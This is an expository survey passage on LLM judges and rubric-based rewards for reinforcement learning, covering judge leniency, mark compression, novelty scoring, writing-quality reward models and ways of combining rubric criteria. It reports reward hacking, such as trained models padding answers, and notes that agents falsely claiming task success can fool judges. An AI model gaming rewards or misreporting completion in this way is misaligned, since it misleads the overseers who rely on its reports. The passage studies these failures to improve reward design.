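Judges of code feedback tend to err in the opposite direction, by missing flaws. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid (an invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that wasn't there). Fourteen LLM judges then assessed the same comments. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern the paper calls agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy can look high despite this bias, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a judge that accepted everything would be right more than 92% of the time.

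Voting helped little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 31%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But valid comments are so much more common that about two in three vetoed comments would be valid. Even a lenient judge can therefore give mostly mistaken penalties when real defects are rare. Jain and colleagues also offer a statistical correction that estimates a model's overall error rate much more accurately, but it can't repair a reward for individual answers because it doesn't identify which comments are wrong.

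Sun and colleagues found similar leniency in judges of computer-use agents, models that operate websites and applications. They collected 1,019 records of agents attempting tasks, had people decide whether each attempt succeeded, and tested 27 models as judges. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. Failed attempts were somewhat more common than successful ones, but that would have produced a ratio of only about 1.3 to one if judges had erred at the same rate on both.

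Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete. Changing the number of screenshots the judges saw made little difference to their accuracy. Removing the agent's written account of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on this account, so an agent that confidently claims success can fool them. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to claim success instead of finishing the task.

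A few judges were strict. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87% of the failed runs but accepted only 81% of the successful ones. On a set of 284 difficult cases, many of which the human labellers had disagreed about, Haiku accepted only 48% of the successful runs, and GPT-5's rate fell from 87% on the full set to 43%. Some of these difficult runs reached the goal by a roundabout route, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring false alarms on unusual work, although a roundabout route to a correct result isn't the same as an original idea.

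The harsh essay markers and the lenient agent judges may both miss flaws that can't be seen in the text alone. A judge can spot a misspelling by reading, but it can find an unsaved file or a false claim about a student's code only by checking the text against something else. A set of planted defects should therefore include both kinds, since a judge tested only on misspellings could look strict and still miss the errors that do the most harm.

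### Weak signals at the top of the scale

A judge may catch errors and still be unable to tell excellent work from good work. A narrow range of marks is one sign of this. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 biology essays by first-year university students. The models' marks were higher on average than the human markers' but closer together, with weak essays gaining marks and strong ones losing them. Kay and colleagues also cite work by Talmi and colleagues on 761 psychology essays, which found that language models gave "middling" marks and reacted too strongly to linguistic features.

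Mathew and colleagues report the same clustering of marks towards the middle. Part of it would appear with any second marker, because a very high mark is often partly due to the first marker's generosity, and the next marker will tend to give a lower one. The narrower spread of the models' marks is better evidence that the models avoid extreme marks, because random disagreement between markers would not make one set of marks less varied than the other.

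Compression harms training when good and excellent answers get the same mark. If a judge only squeezes every mark towards the middle by the same proportion, GRPO undoes the effect when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that judges do give good and excellent work the same mark. They asked judges to grade successful runs on how efficient they were and how well the agent's actions matched the task. On the second question, judges gave the top grade to almost everything. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but its grades would put the better of two runs ahead only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

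### Novelty that judges miss or imagine

Judges of research ideas rarely use either end of the scale. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) converted reviewers' opinions of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference into novelty scores from 1 to 5, then asked seven language models to score a test set of 277 ideas. None of the models correctly identified any idea with a score of 1, and five of the seven never correctly identified a 5. Their average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, while a judge that always answered 3 would have had an average error of 0.86.

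Newer models still have this problem. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and only Gemini 3 Pro correctly placed any ideas in the top or bottom category. Yet the models' written explanations covered roughly 60–80% of the points the human reviewers made. Schopf and colleagues suspected that the models' internal activations contained information missing from their scores, so they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The classifier beat the best alternative method by 22% on average and used the extreme categories more often. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and even its best result was about 25 on a scale where perfect classification scores 100.

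These judges are cautious about high praise, but they aren't fault-finders, because they almost never call an idea unoriginal. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that LLM judges were lenient. It compared the research questions behind published papers with questions that language models wrote from the same background reading. In a sample of 50 comparisons, one human expert found the published question less obvious than GPT-5.5's in 78% of cases, and another did in 56%. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of the same cases, and a second LLM judge preferred it in 52%. The LLM judges' figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each comparison used the best of five generated questions but only one published question.

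The experts said that many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLM judges specifically about narrowness, the judges' scores matched the experts' view better. So the judges could detect the fault but didn't account for it when they rated novelty. Designers can check for this problem by adding decoys to the planted-pair test. Decoys are changes that sound impressive but add nothing, such as a claim to fill a gap in the literature, and a good judge should give them no credit.

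### Telling good writing from competent writing

Creative writing provides the most direct evidence of whether judges notice merits. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of model-written answers in English and Chinese. They removed answers with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, then kept pairs in which at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same answer. In the typical English pair, one answer is creative and the other is competent but predictable, so a judge that only looks for errors has little basis for choosing between them.

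Four conventional reward models, which read an answer and output a score, chose the preferred answer 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast these results with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a benchmark that emphasizes safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. They conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

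The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than those averages suggest. One of the four reward models was built for mathematics. Two of the models have identical English scores in all eight genres, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The answers were only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English answers varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. RewardBench also differs from the new benchmark in more ways than the presence of errors. A planted-pair test would avoid this last problem by using the same original answer for both comparisons.

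Some judges scored above the averages. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 68.7% in English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two other reward models of this type scored between 50% and 63%, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain its success.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The benchmark contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, balanced for length, with readers' votes showing which story they preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers 73% of the time without special training, and the best reward models reached 78% after training on about 44,000 other pairs. Smaller open models used as judges reached only 56–60%.

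Error detection is unlikely to explain much of that success. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing ones felt dry. LitBench may be easier than WritingPreferenceBench because it uses votes from many readers and leaves out pairs with similar vote counts. Adding written reasoning to the trained reward models lowered their accuracy to 72%, which casts doubt on the idea that judging creative work requires such reasoning.

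A judge can also learn about quality from expert edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on paragraphs by language models before and after professional writers edited them. With only 1,000 such pairs, the best version reached 74% on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, where untrained LLM judges did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. The untrained judges did especially badly when comparing human text with model text. In one example, an LLM preferred a model's paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, criticizing her descriptions as literal, and so seems to have mistaken plain prose for a flaw.

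Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's choices 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. But the model was trained on edits that mostly repaired clichés, purple prose and needless explanation, so it may have learned to spot subtler flaws as well as merits. The line between flaws and merits depends on what is ordinary. If most answers come to avoid clichés, for example, avoiding them is no longer a merit and using one becomes a defect.

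### Human raters

Reward models learn from human preferences, so raters' biases could pass into the reward. Psychologists have long studied negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to equally good ones. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), Rozin and Royzman add that people often judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. A rater who did this would give flaws more weight than merits when scoring.

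The bias does not affect every judgement. Skowronski and Carlston, in *Social Judgment and Social Memory* (1987), found that bad behaviour counts for more when people judge someone's morals, while good performance counts for more when they judge ability. Brilliant work is strong evidence of skill because unskilled people rarely produce it, whereas even skilled people sometimes perform badly. The research concerned impressions of people, so it is only a guide to how raters treat model answers. It suggests that raters may focus on flaws when judging deceit or harm and be more forgiving about prose, as the human essay markers were.

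Disagreement about merits may matter more than negativity bias. In Park and Han's study, the reliability of the three readers' average score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the total but 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Such disagreement shrinks the score differences that a Bradley-Terry reward model learns, however much each reader cares about the merit. Raters may also prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency called typicality bias, which a later section covers.

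### Which judges are flaw-oriented

Conventional reward models best fit the description of a judge that notices flaws more than merits. They do well when one answer contains an error or a safety problem, but perform close to chance when both answers are free of flaws and one is better written. This evidence comes from different benchmarks, but it is consistent. LLM essay markers are strict about spelling and grammar in strong essays but lenient about thin content.

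Most LLM judges of code feedback and computer-use agents are too lenient, so a designer who wants safe behaviour needs to improve error detection before making penalties heavier. Judges of novelty avoid both harsh verdicts and high praise. Judges are generally weak at noticing merits. The clearest exceptions are reward models trained on readers' votes or expert edits, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the training data.

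None of these studies ran all three parts of the planted-pair test on the same judge, and false alarms on unusual work have received the least attention. A judge's results can change with its instructions, as they did for essays and research questions. Accuracy among high-scoring answers also depends on how the rubric is written. The test therefore has to use the same judge, instructions and kinds of answer as the training run.

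## Writing criteria for the acceptable and criteria for the good

A judge that can recognize merits will reward them only if the criteria cover them. A rubric for open-ended work therefore needs both minimum requirements that any acceptable answer meets and quality criteria that distinguish a good answer from a merely acceptable one.

### Four categories of criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a common starting point, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and sorts them into four categories. The last column of the table gives each category's share of the criteria for about 20,000 medical questions.

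| Category | What it covers | Weight in the template | Weight in training with a weighted sum | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks, without which the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13% |

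In the template, a pitfall is a small deduction. But for training with a weighted sum, the researchers reworded pitfalls as things to avoid and gave each a weight of 0.9. Avoiding a pitfall then earned almost as much as stating an essential fact and three times as much as an optional merit. Across the medical criteria, pitfalls made up about 16% of the total weight and optional merits about 9%, even though the Optional category includes extra depth, which often separates a good answer from an adequate one.

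The category labels can also mislead. The template requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Taking a point off an answer that fails to mention a risk has the same effect as giving a point to one that mentions it, so a "Does not mention" pitfall is really a presence criterion, which an answer meets by containing something. An answer meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or padding. Classifying criteria by presence or absence shows what a rubric encourages better than their labels or the signs of their weights do.

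*Rubrics as Rewards* also tested what each part of the scheme contributes, using 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Training on the essential criteria alone gave a score of 34.9%, and training on all four categories gave 37.2%, so criteria above the minimum helped a little. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. The paper suggests this is because the model writing the rubrics failed to anticipate the trained model's mistakes. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, which suggests that the exact weights mattered less than the choice of criteria.

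Having a good answer to work from mattered more. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone and 34.8% for rubrics the physicians wrote.

### A two-layer rubric for a short essay

Suppose the prompt is "In 300 to 400 words, explain to a reader with no chemistry why bread goes stale." Bread goes stale mainly because its starch changes, though many people think it simply dries out. Baking leaves the starch soft and disordered, and as the loaf cools and ages, the molecules slowly line up again into firm crystals. This is why bread goes stale even in a sealed bag. It goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter, and reheating partly restores it.

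The first layer contains the requirements that would make a reader reject an essay that failed them.

| Minimum requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Explains staling mainly by the change in the starch, not by loss of water | The judge quotes the explanation |
| Makes no false claim about bread, starch or storage | The judge compares each claim with a reference answer |
| Has 300 to 400 words | A program counts them |
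| Explains each technical term where it first appears | The judge lists the terms |
| Makes each point once and keeps to the subject | The judge quotes any repeated or irrelevant sentence |

The second layer awards up to two points for each quality. It gives one point for partial success, so the policy has a signal to learn from before it can achieve the quality in full.

| Quality criterion | One point | Two points |
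|---|---|---|
| Rules out the common explanation | Gives a fact that drying out cannot explain | Uses that fact to show that drying is not the main cause |
| Puts the explanation to use | Mentions the fridge, freezer or toaster | Uses the change in the starch to explain what happens there |
| Makes the change easy to picture | Describes part of it concretely | Describes it well enough for a reader to draw it |
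| Builds an argument | Most paragraphs follow from the one before | Every paragraph takes up a question that the one before it raises |
| Adds something valuable that no other criterion covers | The judge quotes a useful addition | The addition improves the whole explanation |

Two essays could both meet all five minimum requirements and still score very differently. One explains the starch, describes part of the change concretely, and ends with a tip to keep bread out of the fridge. It gets one point for the concrete description, one for the fridge tip and one for the order of its paragraphs, or 3 out of 10. The other begins with a loaf that has gone hard inside a sealed bag, which rules out drying as the cause. It then uses the starch to explain why the fridge makes the problem worse and why toasting helps. It gets two points each for ruling out drying, using the explanation and building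 an argument, plus one for the concrete description, or 7 out of 10.

A rubric with only the first layer would score both essays 5 out of 5, so the difference between them would provide no training signal for GRPO. The next section covers how to combine the layers into one reward.

### Weak and strong wordings

A quality criterion can fail because it is vague or because an answer can meet it without being any better.

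| Weak wording | What goes wrong | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| The essay is insightful and engaging. | The judge falls back on its own taste or on surface signs of good writing. | The essay uses a fact that drying out cannot explain to show that drying is not the main cause. |
| The essay mentions that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. | A bare list of facts earns the point. | The essay uses the change in the starch to explain why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. |
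| The essay contains an analogy. | Every essay acquires an analogy, apt or not. | A reader could draw the change in the starch from the essay's description. |

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice in its instructions to a rubric-writing model. Each criterion should cover one thing, include all the information the judge needs, and have a definite yes or no answer. A rubric made up entirely of items such as "mentions A" and "mentions B" is poor. As a rule of thumb, the model being graded should fail about half of the criteria. That rule suits the quality layer better than the minimum requirements.

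Some evidence supports the advice that each criterion should cover one thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training gave credit for a criterion and three stronger judges all refused it. In 33% of these cases, the criterion had two conditions and the training judge accepted an answer that met only one. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason or contrast that the criterion required.

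The stronger wordings in the table are open to these mistakes because each one joins two things. But splitting them would no longer reward the connection, since an essay could mention the sealed bag in one paragraph and say in another that drying is not the cause, without relating the two. It is better to keep such a criterion whole and have the judge quote the sentence that makes the connection. Designers can then test the wording on pairs of essays that differ only in that sentence.

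### What existing rubrics reward

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues audited put most of their weight on what a response should contain, which does not fit the worry that rubrics give too much weight to flaws. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Criteria that require one specific statement, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy, made up 49.4% alone. Even HealthBench, which physicians wrote and which includes items with negative points, had 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. That balance could be another reason why training without pitfalls did not lower scores on HealthBench in the earlier test.

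Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts. The training judge was fairly accurate, agreeing with the majority of the three stronger judges on about 92% of criteria. The stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without them.

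Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Rating without a rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. They met more of the presence criteria (42.5% of the weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the absence criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The model failed by padding its answers and making errors, rather than by saying too little to avoid mistakes. The errors seem to have come mainly from the length. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria usually made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was nearly the same.

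The trained model does look more cautious in one way, since it met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, up from 25.6%. But these criteria reward the model for adding a disclaimer, so a reward for including things can also produce defensive writing. The model's safety rating still fell slightly.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between the rubrics' structure and the padding correlational. They did not train a second model on a more balanced set of criteria, and they trained each model only once. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges also had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which put the trained model at a disadvantage. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but judges without these instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

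The failure also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine and attributes much of it to adding up points for each criterion instead of requiring some criteria to be met together. But on writing tasks, judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. A rubric that mostly checks whether things are present may do less harm where an answer has fewer facts to get wrong.

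### Raising the weight of absence criteria

If rubrics reward inclusion too much, the obvious fix is to give absence criteria more weight. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same base model and medical prompts. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge given no rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length in characters |
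|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard rubric with heavier absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Standard rubric plus two general criteria, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric coverage combined with a score for each sentence | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The untrained model's answers averaged 2,432 characters, so none of the first three rewards came close to controlling length. There are two likely reasons. First, absence criteria started with so little weight that doubling it would still leave presence criteria with 83% of the total. Second, a general criterion is judged once for the whole answer. One of the two additions required every part of the answer to be necessary, with nothing repeated or padded. Almost any long answer fails that test, and if all the answers in a GRPO group fail it,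 removing one padded paragraph earns no extra reward.

### Scoring each sentence

The last reward in the table, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, gives partial credit for cutting padding. It combines recall and precision, two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the answer meets. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The F-score combines the two:

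F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical example, a concise answer has 10 sentences, of which 7 are necessary and correct, and a padded answer has 40, of which 12 are necessary and correct.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | Simple average | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A single correct sentence | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

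Recall alone ranks the padded answer highest. The simple average ranks the concise one highest but still gives the single sentence more than half marks. F₁ stays low unless recall and precision are both reasonably high. In the experiment, training on the simple average gave slightly higher precision than training on F₁, but recall was 26.2% rather than 32.5%. A more general form of the score, F_β, gives recall more weight when β is above 1 (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Setting it to 1.25 brought recall to 35.8%, about the same as the standard rubric's 35.7%, with answers less than half as long.

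The judge must also decide which sentences are necessary. Ryu and colleagues give each criterion one point of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences repeat the same fact, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer. In a check on 40 answers, deleting the sentences this method marked as unnecessary barely reduced coverage until 40% of all sentences were gone. Asking the judge directly whether each sentence was necessary worked less well in training, with a win rate of 44.0%.

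Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for comparing answers as Mahmoud and colleagues did, so these win rates also depend on a judge that was told to count padding against an answer. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the win rate of a variant that produced much longer answers rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the three rubric-coverage rewards with the different instructions, so the gap between those rewards and FORK may be smaller than the table suggests.

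The simple preference reward did almost as well as FORK on win rate without scoring sentences, but it covered less of the rubric, with a recall of 27.5%. Comparison with a decent answer may be enough for a designer who cares mainly about overall quality, while the sentence score is more useful when the answer must also cover particular facts.

FORK is meant to remove padding, but it could also make answers blander. It treats a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, so an apt joke or an unexpected example counts as padding unless the rubric's author foresaw it. The essay rubric's last quality criterion, for valuable additions that no other criterion covers, would protect some of these sentences. Ryu and colleagues tested only medical and scientific questions, where blandness matters less.

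*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a different fix, which is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones.

### Why the best answers matter most

Criteria that penalize padding and errors keep an answer acceptable, but Zhang and colleagues argue that training depends far more on ranking the best answers correctly than on ranking weaker ones. In the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, an answer's probability grows with e^(reward/β), so the highest-scoring answers dominate.

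To isolate the effect of mistakes in the ranking, they suppose that the true quality of the reference model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward puts some answers in the wrong order but has the same even spread. The policy then moves the same distance from the reference model whatever the mistakes are, and its average quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u.

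When β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. A perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.90. The average is still 0.90 after rounding if the reward reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, but it falls to 0.60 if the reward reverses the order of the best half.

A judge still has to catch flaws. In the calculation, a reward that misranks bad answers among themselves still gives all of them low scores. But if the judge mistakes a dangerous answer for an excellent one, that answer lands at the top of the scale, where mistakes do the most harm. A rubric therefore needs enough absence criteria to keep bad answers away from the top and enough quality criteria to rank the answers there correctly.

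### Finding new criteria by comparing two great answers

Zhang and colleagues find quality criteria by comparing strong answers. They score a pool of answers with the current rubric and have a language model identify what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers. The model rewrites the rubric to reflect the difference, and the process repeats with the new top two.

In one example, two answers both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and the first rubric gave each 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan and for naming other nerves the clot could affect. Only one answer met them, and it scored 25 out of 27 while the other scored 22.

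They tested the method on 1,000 prompts by checking how often the rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1, which they treated as the true judge. The stronger answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from its base version.

| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
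| Revised with one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties counted as mistakes, so the first rubric's 40.3% doesn't mean it did worse than guessing. Some of the improvement probably came from breaking ties. Even the best rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the stronger pairs.

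The revisions also helped in training. On medical questions, the model trained with the first rubric beat Qwen3-8B in 21.7% of comparisons. Revising the rubric with four great pairs raised this to 31.4%, and using four pairs from varied models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so some of that gain could reflect its own preferences. But the HealthBench score, which is based on physicians' criteria, also rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the varied pairs. The varied pairs gave the best training results despite slightly lower accuracy on the stronger answers, so that accuracy doesn't fully explain the training results.

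The quality of the answers being compared also influences the kind of criteria the comparison produces. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the revisions to the medical rubrics, 56.5% of those that introduced penalties or prohibitions came from comparing good answers and the rest from comparing great ones. Comparing great answers more often led to stricter standards of evidence or to breaking a complex criterion into parts. The differences are small, but they make sense because a weaker answer is more likely to contain an obvious mistake, and the easiest criterion to write is one that forbids it.

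The same method would work for the bread essay. A designer could take two essays that both score 7, ask experienced readers which is better, and work out why. Perhaps the better one explains why fresh bread is soft before it explains why old bread is hard. The new criterion should describe how that helps the reader, since "mentions why fresh bread is soft" would only add another fact to the list.

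### Can a checklist reward originality?

Some critics object that the qualities people most value in writing can't be put into a rubric at all. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. A checklist can confirm that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a forgettable poem also meets all three criteria.

Adding abstract qualities to a list of criteria may not help. Surge AI describes an automatic grader for creative writing that scored stories on originality, avoidance of clichés and other qualities. The grader preferred a story with a metaphor in nearly every sentence, which expert readers found excessive to the point of parody. Its lowest reported rate of agreement with expert writers was 43%. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the expert judgements it recommends instead,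 but the example shows how a policy could satisfy an "originality" criterion with decoration.

Specific criteria for good writing can make it less original. If a rubric gives points for opening with an unexpected image, every answer will soon open with one, and the device will stop being original. The rubric's author also can't list techniques they haven't thought of.

A rubric may still reward originality if the judge compares answers with one another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the model compared every pair of stories in a group on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. Training added a criterion every 100 steps. The newest received half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

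Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On an automated fiction benchmark, the trained model reached a win rate of about 75% after 1,300 steps, while a model trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores levelled off at 55–65%. The fixed rubric also reduced output entropy more. The two methods differ both in how they score stories and in when they introduce criteria, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference helped more. Readers also chose the story they preferred overall, which may not have been the more original one.

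The objection holds for criteria that list contents, but it is probably weaker against criteria that a judge applies by comparison. Under the essay rubric's open criterion for valuable additions, the judge could decide which of two essays adds more. This criterion should probably carry modest weight at first, since even the human readers in Park and Han's study agreed only weakly about creativity. A judge that sees only two essays also can't know that the policy opens every essay with the same sealed bag.

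## Combining minimum requirements with a score for quality

The bread essay's rubric has two layers, but training needs a single number for each essay. There are four main ways to get one. A weighted sum adds up the points for every criterion the essay meets. A pass/fail score is 1 if the essay meets every minimum requirement and 0 otherwise. A veto is a sum that drops to zero if the judge finds a forbidden fault, such as a false claim. A gate gives zero to an essay that misses any minimum requirement and scores the rest by adding points for their merits.

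### Three essays under four rules

Suppose a shorter rubric has two essential requirements worth 5 points each: explaining staling by the change in the starch, and explaining every technical term. Three quality criteria are worth 2 points each: ruling out drying as the cause, explaining the effect of the fridge, and making the change easy to picture.

The policy writes three essays. The plain one meets both essentials but has none of the merits. The complete one meets both essentials and has two of the three merits. The brilliant one has all three merits but leaves "retrogradation" and "amylopectin" unexplained, so a reader who knows no chemistry would get lost. The table gives each essay's score, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

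| Rule | Complete | Plain | Brilliant, one essential missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 14 (+1.37) | 10 (−0.98) | 11 (−0.39) |
| Pass/fail | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Veto on false claims | 14 (+1.37) | 10 (−0.98) | 11 (−0.39) |
| Gate | 14 (+1.02) | 10 (+0.34) | 0 (−1.36) |

The weighted sum ranks the essay that loses its reader above the plain one. Pass/fail corrects this but rewards the plain and complete essays equally, so it doesn't signal which is better. The veto has no effect here because the brilliant essay contains no false claims. If it did, the veto would give it a zero, as the gate does when an essay lacks an essential.

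The gate ranks the essays as a reader probably would. But it also makes the plain essay more likely, and it shrinks the gap in advantage between the complete and plain essays from 2.35 to 0.68, because the score of zero accounts for most of the spread in the group's scores.

A weighted sum can produce the same order if each essential is worth more than all the merits combined. If each essential is worth 7 points, the scores are 18, 14 and 13, and the advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Training then discourages the plain essay, though less than the incomplete one.

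### How much risk each rule tolerates

The rules also differ in how often a bold essay must succeed to be worth attempting. Suppose a bold essay always earns all three merits but sometimes misses one essential, while a plain essay always meets both essentials and earns no merits.

| Rule | Bold, succeeds | Bold, fails | Plain | Success rate at which boldness pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, essentials worth 5 each | 16 | 11 | 10 | Any |
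| Sum, essentials worth 7 each | 20 | 13 | 14 | Above 14% |
| Gate, essentials worth 2 each | 10 | 0 | 4 | Above 40% |
| Gate, essentials worth 5 each | 16 | 0 | 10 | Above 63% |
| Pass/fail | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Under a gate, the threshold is B / (B + M), where B is the credit for meeting all the essentials and M is the credit for the merits. A designer can therefore encourage ambition by giving less credit for merely passing, and the gate still makes the essentials compulsory. The 40% version seems reasonable for the bread essay, since a failed essay does little harm. Giving more credit for passing makes sense when a missing essential could hurt someone.

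But B should not be zero, because a plain essay would then score the same as a failed one. The policy would earn no extra reward for meeting the essentials until it also achieved a merit.

### When every answer passes

If all the answers in a group pass, a pass/fail score gives each of them 1, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This becomes more common as the policy improves. When the policy passes 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only passing answers, and when it passes 99% of the time, 92% do. A gate combined with a quality score still distinguishes between passing answers. Scores of 14, 12 and 10 produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training makes plain answers less likely even when no answer in the group fails.

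Gates have the opposite problem on hard prompts. If the policy meets all the essentials only 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers will score all zeros. A sum that gives the essentials heavy weights avoids this, because an answer that misses one essential still scores higher than an answer that misses two.

Scores that are close together can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, the true quality of those answers improves slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks them. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. The variance of a pass/fail score falls from 0.25 when half the answers pass to about 0.01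 when 99% do.

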